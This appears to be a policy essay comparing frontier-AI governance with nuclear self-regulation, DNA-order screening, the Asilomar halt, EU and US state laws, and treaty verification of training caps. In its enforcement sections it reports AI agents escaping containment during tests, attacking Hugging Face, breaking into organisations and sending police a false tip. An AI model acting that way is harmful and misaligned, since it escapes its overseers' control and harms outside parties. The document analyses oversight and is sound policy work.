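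At the end, the plant receives a score from 1 to 5, and the team tells the utility's chief executive the result in person. Between visits, the institute tracks each plant's data and steps in more often at the weak ones. According to Rees, the institute also showed chief executives one another's ratings at a private annual meeting, so a poor performer had to face the people whose businesses he was endangering. Utility executives also controlled the institute. In 2007, its board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

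Poorly run nuclear plants risked federal shutdowns and the loss of senior executives as well as embarrassment. In 1987, federal regulators shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations then criticised the owner's management so severely that the company's chairman and president left. King and Lenox, who borrow Rees's description of the federal regulator as a "gorilla in the closet", note that the institute has twice shown it assessments of plants, and that the regulator ordered a shutdown in one case.

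Insurers add regular financial pressure, since the operators' mutual insurer ties its cover and premiums to peer inspection. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers still refer to the institute's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Jack Devanney, a fierce critic of the federal regulator, thinks a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership effectively compulsory.

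Unlike a certifier, the institute does not publish its ratings. Managers may be franker with inspectors when they know a bad score will not reach the newspapers, but the system then relies on the few people who see the scores, rather than the public, to put pressure on a weak operator.

### How much of the safety gain belongs to INPO

American reactors now have far fewer unplanned shutdowns than they once did, and their safety equipment is more reliable. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that the institute had made today's standards possible, and called its inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". His opinion is more credible because his own agency could have claimed the credit.

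Nobody can test that opinion the way King and Lenox tested Responsible Care. Every utility joined the institute, so there are no outside plants for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite this problem as a reason for studying chemicals instead of more concentrated industries.

Several other things changed at about the same time. After Three Mile Island, the regulator imposed many new requirements on equipment, staffing and training. Operators gained decades of experience, and large companies bought plants from smaller ones. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, lists INPO as one cause of two decades of improvement, alongside the utilities' own safety culture, a strong regulator and rules that focus on the largest risks.

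The institute's leaders have been fairly modest about its role. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, a senior executive at the institute, says that utility teams deserve "the bulk of the credit". James Ellis, the institute's former chief executive, told a Stanford audience that self-regulation was "not perfect and not sufficient". In 2002, after inspectors from both the institute and the regulator had been visiting the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years, workers there found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

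Safety was also profitable. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, not counting the benefit of keeping the power on. Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled the institute's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Catherine Hausman's "Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety" (2014) found that safety did not get worse, and by some measures improved, when utilities sold plants to companies that had to compete on price. Operators therefore had their own financial reasons to follow good advice, which makes it harder to say how much the institute's pressure mattered.

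The institute probably made plants safer, though nobody knows by how much. It did so in an industry where the regulator could close a plant and a well-run reactor made more money. Reactor start-ups may soon provide some of the missing evidence. Of nine in a government programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined the institute's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Aalo, one of the others, said it was too early to commit before it knew how the regulator would oversee small reactors.

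Meanwhile, the regulator was planning fewer inspections at existing plants, which Nieh justified partly by the industry's strong safety culture. That culture developed alongside demanding inspections, and operators may not maintain it as well without them.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that synthesise DNA receive a genetic sequence from a customer and send back the physical molecule. Nearly all orders are harmless, but a few could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. In 2009, five leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol.

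Under the protocol, software compares each ordered sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins, and a specialist examines any worrying match. The company also checks who the customer is and asks for evidence of a legitimate purpose before it fills a sensitive order. It can refuse the order or contact the authorities.

The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity, but they may prevent a smaller share of the danger. In most markets, customers have some reason to avoid a careless supplier, whereas a customer who wants to cause harm has a reason to find one. A single firm that doesn't screen could therefore undo much of what the others achieve.

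Honest customers have little reason to choose a company that screens its orders, since they receive the same DNA, perhaps later and at a higher price. If screening costs $3 an order, a firm that skips it can undercut its rivals by 3 per cent on a $100 order. If better technology cuts the price of that order to $30 and screening still costs $3, the firm can undercut them by 10 per cent. The price disadvantage of screening therefore grows as DNA gets cheaper, unless screening gets cheaper too. Some groups now offer free screening software, which helps, but companies still have to pay specialists to investigate doubtful customers.

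The consortium can expel a member that stops screening, but the firm could keep selling DNA, with lower costs. Outsiders would struggle to notice that it had stopped, because companies deliver ordinary orders without incident whether they screen well or badly.

Researchers have tested providers' screening by placing orders, the nearest equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. In 2024, a team at MIT reported that nearly all of 38 providers, including consortium members, had shipped material that good screening should have stopped, so membership alone is not evidence of effective screening. The following year, a group led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools for designing proteins could produce sequences that screening software missed. The group worked with the software's developers on a fix before publishing, but the updated software still missed some sequences.

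Governments have moved slowly from advice towards rules. In the United States, export controls and rules on particular pathogens already applied to some DNA orders, but companies could choose whether to screen the rest. In 2024, the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from providers that declared they screened. Firms that didn't screen would have lost those customers, which would have removed the cost disadvantage of screening in that part of the market. In May 2025, a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The administration's AI plan that July called for enforcement that did not rely on companies' own declarations. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would make screening compulsory for all providers.

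The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The Act needed approval from the European Parliament and member governments to become law. Britain published detailed guidance for providers and their customers in October 2024, but compliance was voluntary. In all three places, the companies that screened had shown it was workable years before legislators seriously considered requiring it.

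### A voluntary halt that worked

Biologists are the best-known example of researchers who stopped work because they feared where it might lead. By 1973, they could join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including some that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Several members were leaders in the field and would have to postpone their own work.

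About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the halted recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk of each experiment, and that some experiments were still too dangerous to try. The halt had lasted about seven months, and no one is known to have broken it.

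Berg's committee had also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to prepare guidelines. The NIH issued them in June 1976, less than two years after the voluntary halt began, and laboratories that depended on its grants had to comply. Researchers who broke the rules could lose funding. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his grants after he tested gene therapy on patients abroad in 1980 without the necessary approval.

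Scientists gave up little in the halt compared with what companies would give up by pausing a race. The halt covered a few kinds of experiment, it was clearly temporary, and the scientists who could do the work mostly knew one another. They competed for discoveries and prizes, but they had almost no products to sell. Genentech, the first company built around the new technique, was not founded until 1976. Companies had to follow the guidelines only if they took federal grants, though many said they would follow them anyway.

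### What frontier AI has in common with them

Frontier AI is closer to nuclear power than to chemicals in its number of companies. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so their leaders could easily meet and would quickly notice if one were absent. Each company's conduct also affects the others' reputations to some extent.

Competition makes peer inspection much harder for frontier AI developers than it was for nuclear utilities. When the institute began, most utilities sold electricity in their own territories, so a utility in Georgia lost nothing by helping one in Illinois run its plant better. Frontier developers compete for the same customers. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's study because rivals could have used it to speed up, and it would probably not welcome inspectors on loan from OpenAI. An AI version of the institute would need experts who understood the work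 but did not work for a competitor, and METR had only six people inside Anthropic.

AI also has no equivalent of the American inventory of toxic emissions. Because the law made every large plant report the same figures, whether or not its owner had joined Responsible Care, King and Lenox could show that the scheme was not working. They thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Frontier AI developers decide most of what they reveal about their internal tests, security and incidents, so members of an AI standards body could fall behind non-members without anyone being able to prove it.

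The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have about as much power over its members as the DNA consortium has over its own, because a developer could leave and keep operating without a nuclear-style licence or a certificate of insurance. Like DNA companies, AI developers face some customers who want the least careful supplier. If most developers block requests for help with a cyberattack, an attacker can turn to one that doesn't, or download a model and remove its safeguards.

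Governments would also have less influence over AI developers through public funding than they had over biologists after Asilomar. Most of the biologists needed public grants, whereas Anthropic raised more than $100 billion from investors in a single share sale. A government could still refuse to buy from careless developers, but those developers have many other customers.

Frontier developers share the nuclear operators' interest in reliability. A coding agent that deletes a customer's files is bad for business, much as an unplanned shutdown is, and an industry body could help its members prevent such failures. The nuclear institute mostly asked operators to do things that kept their reactors running. Holding back a model is different, because a developer that waits several months before training its next model gives up time that its rivals can use.

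## Binding rules on frontier developers

Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the Future of Life Institute's safety survey, and the institute could not make them. A law can bind such companies without their consent. It can also remove much of the commercial disadvantage of being careful. In Gan's model of three companies, one that stops alone for a safety test becomes less likely to win, but if a rule makes all three stop, their chances don't change.

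These benefits depend on companies obeying the rule. In the race game, a firm that plays safe against an unsafe rival earns nothing, so a law that only careful firms follow leaves those firms worse off. To prevent this, a government has to define the duty, find and prove breaches, and impose sanctions that survive appeals and political pressure.

### The first European case

The European Union's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, their developers must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. It spent that year talking with developers about compliance. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to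 AI Act obligations*, it still calls these talks a "first tool of choice".

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that about ten companies received questions about safety and about 20 about copyright. Some of the recipients were in China, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Companies can be fined for ignoring these requests or giving misleading answers, which is not the case with the institute's survey.

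The hardest questions are about how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

It is not clear that the Act covers either case. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The agents escaped during tests, and lawyers cited in Constantin's article say the exemption covers testing. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if the Act did not apply before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans similarly say in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal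 EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company should also find it harder to claim the exemption for a model that was already on sale when it was tested.

The Commission relies heavily on companies to tell it when something has gone wrong. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. In August, the Commission opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Under *Article 92*, it can also demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

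The EU AI Office's safety unit employs only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. That is about four for each of the ten or so developers it questioned on safety, while METR has six people inside Anthropic alone.

To fine a company, the Commission has to show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. An escape does not prove negligence, because a careful company can have an accident. The Commission needs to know which safeguards the company had considered and why it thought they were enough, and most of that evidence is in the company's files. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what they had changed since. In an open letter that month, campaigners and researchers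 pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power.

*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

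Political pressure can begin long before an appeal. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg says formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions. The Commission planned to open them in December or January, but its spokesperson said when the news broke in early December that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Four months is a long time in frontier AI, though it is short for a European investigation, since competition cases often take years.

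### When breaking a rule pays

A government can do fairly well at each stage of enforcement and still let most offenders go unpunished. Suppose it finds 80 per cent of breaches, can prove 70 per cent of those, imposes a fine in 75 per cent of the cases it can prove, and keeps 80 per cent of its fines on appeal. A company that breaks the rule then has about a one-in-three chance of paying (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.34).

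Considering only the money, a breach pays when

gain from the breach > chance of sanction × fine.

The EU caps fines at 3 per cent of annual turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. If the company had a one-in-three chance of receiving the maximum fine, its expected fine would be $0.5 billion. If skipping a safety test brought a model to market four weeks early, and each week added $200 million in profit, the company would gain $0.8 billion. The chance of a maximum fine would have to exceed 53 per cent to make that breach unprofitable. A breach worth more than $1.5 billion would be profitable even if the fine were certain.

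The cap is weaker for a fast-growing company because it depends on the previous year's turnover. If turnover had risen from $10 billion to $50 billion in a year, the maximum fine would be $300 million, or 0.6 per cent of current sales. Small developers face a larger threat relative to their size, because the €15 million alternative applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15 per cent of it.

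Even the maximum fine is tiny compared with what a leading developer might win. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October 2026. A fine of 3 per cent of that would be $2.4 billion, or about 0.16 per cent of the $1.5 trillion valuation at which it sold its shares. In the race game with a 0.6 risk of disaster, by contrast, the careless firm had to lose about 44 per cent of the prize.

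Companies have reasons besides fines to obey the law. A finding of negligence could help injured people sue, and many managers follow rules without working out the expected fine. The gain from a breach also varies a lot between duties. A frontier developer gains little by not publishing a safety document, and anyone can see that the document is missing, so a modest fine should be enough to deter a breach. A duty to delay a model is much harder to enforce with fines, because breaking it could gain the company months over its rivals.

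### Taking a model off the market

The European Commission has a stronger power under *Article 93*, which lets it ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model or restrict its availability. A developer that refuses risks another fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover. The Commission can also ask for safeguards if its own evaluation gives serious grounds to fear a systemic risk. If the developer offers suitable safeguards during talks, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

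Suppose the company with a $50 billion turnover makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, all from its main model. Withdrawing the model there for six months would cost it $5 billion in sales. If the chance of withdrawal were also one in three, the expected loss would be about $1.7 billion, more than three times the expected fine. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost sales, since the company would save some running costs, but the expected loss would still be much larger than the expected fine.

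The Commission may be much less willing to use this power. If the chance of withdrawal were one in 20, the expected loss would fall to $0.25 billion, half the expected fine. Withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that rely on the model, so officials may hesitate most over the most widely used models. A temporary restriction on one dangerous feature would harm customers less, so it might be a more believable threat.

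Withdrawing a model can prevent harm, whereas a fine comes afterwards. But the Commission cannot retrieve copies that users have already downloaded, and a ban on sales does not affect a model that its developer uses only internally. The Hugging Face attack began during a test, before any sale of the model's work was at issue. To prevent that kind of accident, a regulator needs power over training and testing, where the Act is least clear.

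### Three state laws

In the United States, the main rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states. The table compares them with the EU's. The thresholds in powers of ten refer to the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model.

| | Who has duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, keep models secure | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | European Commission | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
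| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with thresholds close to California's | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney General, with a new state oversight office | January 2027 |
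| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours, pay for yearly audits | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for later violations | Reports go to the emergency agency and Attorney General | January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028 |

None of these laws requires a developer to get a licence before training a model or limits how fast it may develop the next one. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three together still set a national standard in practice, because their requirements are similar and frontier developers operate throughout the country.

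The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework, according to an analysis for the Legislature. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes' sales for a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion. Penalties could add up, but the company would need 1,500 violations at the maximum penalty to owe as much as the EU's maximum fine.

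The company also writes the framework. It must publish any material change and a short reason for it within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation. A developer that finds a safeguard inconvenient could therefore remove it lawfully, as long as it publishes the change and a reason. The law mainly punishes companies whose actions don't match their statements, and gives outsiders a dated record of when a company lowered its standards.

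From January 2027, a state office must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, including those in which a model causes, or creates a serious risk of, death, serious injury or loss of control. Because the reports don't start until then, outsiders had no official summary of the law's first year by the end of 2026. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the reports will combine the incidents and remove names. That may encourage companies to report more frankly, but customers won't be able to use the reports to avoid a careless developer.

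The Illinois law is clearer than the EU's about what happens before a model goes on sale. Large developers must regularly send the state emergency agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of frontier models, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). A public body will therefore hear about risks that no customer could see, although the requirement doesn't stop a company from using a dangerous model in its own research. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that staff will have confidential channels for raising concerns, which could reveal risks that an employer left out.

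### Audits required by law

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift away from relying on companies' own reports. A developer that dislikes its auditor's findings can no longer choose to skip audits, and its large competitors have to pay for audits too.

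Illinois makes audits compulsory, but the developer still hires the auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Factory audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, but auditors became much more honest only when factories no longer chose or paid them and other people checked their work. Illinois could copy parts of that system, for instance by having a second team repeat a sample of the auditor's tests.

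The auditor checks whether a company complied with the law, and much of the law requires the company to follow a framework that it wrote itself. An honest auditor could therefore pass a developer whose framework was too weak. A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety leader, told KSL that the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks", so an auditor may report on models that the company has already replaced.

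### The federal government

The federal government has mostly moved away from binding rules since January 2025. On the first day of his second term, Trump repealed a Biden executive order partly meant to guard against AI's risks. His administration also cancelled requirements for developers to share safety test results with the government, KSL reports.

The administration has tried to prevent states from setting their own AI rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year restriction on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI regulation, arguing that a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. This one directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.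 The administration also sought a national law that would override state laws.

A single national law would spare companies from following several sets of rules, and it could be stricter than any of them. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them with comparable duties, the United States would be left with the voluntary accord of September 2026 and general laws such as those on consumer protection and negligence.

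The White House has sometimes spoken as though developers already had a federal duty to be open. After Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House told KSL that notification and remediation were "not optional", but it didn't directly answer questions about how it would monitor companies under the accord. Trump also appointed a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the United States ahead in AI. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, who is helping to promote the industry while the Federal Trade Commission, which he chairs, investigates it.

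The federal position could change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys cited in the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. To pass a law, they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

### What regulators don't know

Developers know far more about their models than regulators do. Virkkunen admits that the most advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate, and says evaluators need time and great expertise. In the race game, rules against risk-taking help competitors in the dilemma zone but hurt them in the innovation zone, and a regulator may not know which zone they are in.

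A regulator can reduce this disadvantage by putting the burden of proof on the developer. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a European standard has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission can hire experts to examine that evidence, which is easier than discovering every danger itself. But it still needs enough skilled staff to recognise a bad argument, and a developer may not understand its own model well enough to make a good argument.

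Rules also go out of date. A threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations, for example, is easy to check, but developers may find ways to make a dangerous model with fewer. Legislators can avoid this by writing a general duty, such as the AI Act's requirement that tests reflect "the state of the art", and letting experts update the details. It is then less clear what counts as a breach, and lawyers can argue for years about whether a company's tests were good enough.

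The EU has postponed another part of the AI Act, its rules on "high-risk" uses of AI such as recruitment and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up national authorities. The postponement did not cover the duties on general-purpose models.

### Rules that favour the industry

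Companies may persuade regulators to serve the industry instead of the public, which economists call regulatory capture. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Frontier developers have the money to lobby and much of the expertise that legislators need. They might push for weak rules that cost them little, or for strict ones that only large companies can afford to follow.

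California's law looks more like the first kind. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some types of reportable incident to those that caused harm. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier proposals would also have required a "kill switch" for some AI and third-party audits. These changes suited developers but don't prove capture on their own, because legislators may have had their own doubts about the stricter version or feared that companies would leave the state.

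Self-regulation doesn't solve this problem, since developers then write all the rules. Companies find it harder to control the outcome when several governments can regulate them. Illinois adopted compulsory audits less than a year after California settled for a law without them.

Rules can also burden small companies more than large ones. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 10 per cent for one with $50 million. California gives lighter duties to frontier developers with revenue below $500 million. This protects competition, but a start-up with few customers could still train a dangerous model. A government could instead give every developer of a dangerous model the same safety duties and use public money to help small companies pay for the tests.

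### Bad law and weak enforcement

When a rule fails to restrain developers, the law may be badly designed or the government may be unwilling to enforce it. A useful test is whether a determined, well-staffed regulator could fix the problem under the existing law. California's Attorney General can't collect more than $1 million for a violation, however determined the office is. If the EU's research exemption covers the summer's attacks, legislators will have to change the Act, because more staff at the AI Office won't help.

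The Commission could, however, hire more than 40 people for its safety unit. According to Uuk, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, said enforcement of the Act was not at the level he would like. The president and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow.

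The two kinds of failure can also cause each other. A legislature that wants to avoid confronting companies may write a weak law, and a regulator may leave a strong power unused because the law is unclear and the regulator would probably lose in court.

There isn't enough evidence yet to say which is the larger problem for frontier AI. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect by December 2026, and the first audits under the Illinois law cannot begin before 2028. American developers published or updated safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, so the laws may have made companies disclose more. That doesn't show that their models became safer or were released later.

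The European case should be more informative because it concerns actual harm to outsiders. If the Commission investigates and the court decides that the research exemption protects a company whose test agents attack outsiders, the law itself is flawed. If the Commission has a good case but drops it to avoid a trade dispute with Washington, the law will have failed for lack of political will.

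## Enforcing limits across borders

A law can stop every developer in one country but leave developers elsewhere free to carry on. When one country restricts an activity, some of it moves abroad, which climate economists call leakage. Suppose a country bans training runs that carry 100 units of risk, and runs carrying 60 of those units move to other countries. If the runs are equally dangerous there, the ban removes 40 units of risk. But if they are 1.5 times as dangerous because developers abroad take less care, the runs that moved carry 90 units and the ban removes only 10. At that level of danger, the ban would increase total risk if more than two-thirds of the work moved.

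### What has moved so far

It is easier to find companies that threatened to leave a jurisdiction than companies that left. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave.

Companies have been more willing to withhold products. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU about four months after its first release elsewhere, and in 2024 Meta kept models that handle images as well as text out of the EU. These cases mainly involved privacy law and regulatory uncertainty, so they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to safety rules. A developer that withholds a product from Europe also still trains its next model, so Europeans go without the product while the race continues.

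Older industries provide some evidence of relocation. In "Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect" (2008), Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor found that the American industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico.

The best evidence for AI concerns computing, which a company can move abroad without relocating. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that data centres in Southeast Asia have increasingly rented computing to Chinese customers since then. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. These are projections, but they suggest that Chinese developers got around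 part of the restriction by sending their work abroad.

A government can limit leakage by regulating what any company sells in its territory, wherever the company is based, as the EU does when it threatens foreign developers with fines. Such rules don't cover models that developers use only in their own research, so the countries where developers train those models would have to agree on a limit.

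### What a limit between states needs

No court can force a powerful state to obey a treaty, so each party must be able to check whether the others are complying and respond if they aren't. The forbidden activity must leave signs that outsiders can observe. When those signs are ambiguous, inspectors need a right to visit, without exposing more secrets than the host will tolerate. The other parties must also be willing to penalise a violator, even when doing so harms their own interests.

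Nuclear test bans show how these conditions shape an agreement. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake. By 1963, the Soviet Union had offered about three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert; both were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, and both countries continued them.

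### Two weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not prove what had happened. They learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia,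 Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's facilities, but the arrangement broke down over access to sensitive sites, including Russian military laboratories.

Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. Supporters thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder. Verification is difficult because a laboratory can use the same equipment and microbes to develop a vaccine or a weapon. It can also grow a dangerous quantity from a small sample, so a violator doesn't need to keep a stockpile that inspectors could find.

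The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger verification. Its members declare their weapons and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check them. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, although none ever has. By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States and Russia missed their deadlines by years, but inspectors could see how much remained.

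The violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention involved weapons that governments had not declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but investigators found that its forces later used sarin and chlorine. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, suspected that more than 100 chemical weapons sites might remain, far more than Syria had declared. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence.

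Punishment was inconsistent. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats after Salisbury, and the United States and its allies bombed Syrian facilities in 2018. But Russia used its veto to end the joint UN inquiry that had blamed Syria's government for a sarin attack and several chlorine attacks, and OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

The table compares the two conventions with a possible limit on large AI training runs.

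| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Large AI training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors could count | Very little | Tonnes of agent and the chemicals used to make it | AI chips and large data centres |
| Legitimate uses | Vaccines, medicine, biodefence | Much of the chemical industry | Nearly every commercial use of AI |
| Inspection rights | None | Routine and short-notice | None yet |
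| What an inspection might expose | Drug research and biodefence secrets | Industrial processes | Model weights, training methods, military uses |
| Hardest violation to find | A small laboratory programme | An undeclared stock | A smaller or dispersed training run |

A limit on the largest training runs would partly resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention, because such runs need a lot of equipment. As the equipment needed for a dangerous model shrinks, enforcement becomes more like that for biological weapons.

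### What outsiders can see of AI training

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the verification of a training limit into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that monitored chips obey the rules, that new chips go to monitored data centres, and that nobody has a large hidden collection of older chips. The two researchers, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, consider only what is technically possible, not law, cost or politics.

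New chips are probably the easiest to track, because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced processors. Three firms supply the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore count chips as they leave a handful of factories.

Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify many of the other owners, but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Inspectors could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. A separate Epoch project, which looked only for large facilities, located 15 per cent of the chips.

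Large data centres are visible because they need a lot of power and distinctive cooling equipment. Satellites can reliably pick out those that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick for computing power. Smaller ones look much like ordinary commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

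Whether a facility of that size matters depends on the cap, and proposed caps on a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach 10²⁷, a month to reach 10²⁵ and three days to reach 10²⁴. Satellites could therefore help a great deal in enforcing the loosest cap but would give little assurance about the strictest.

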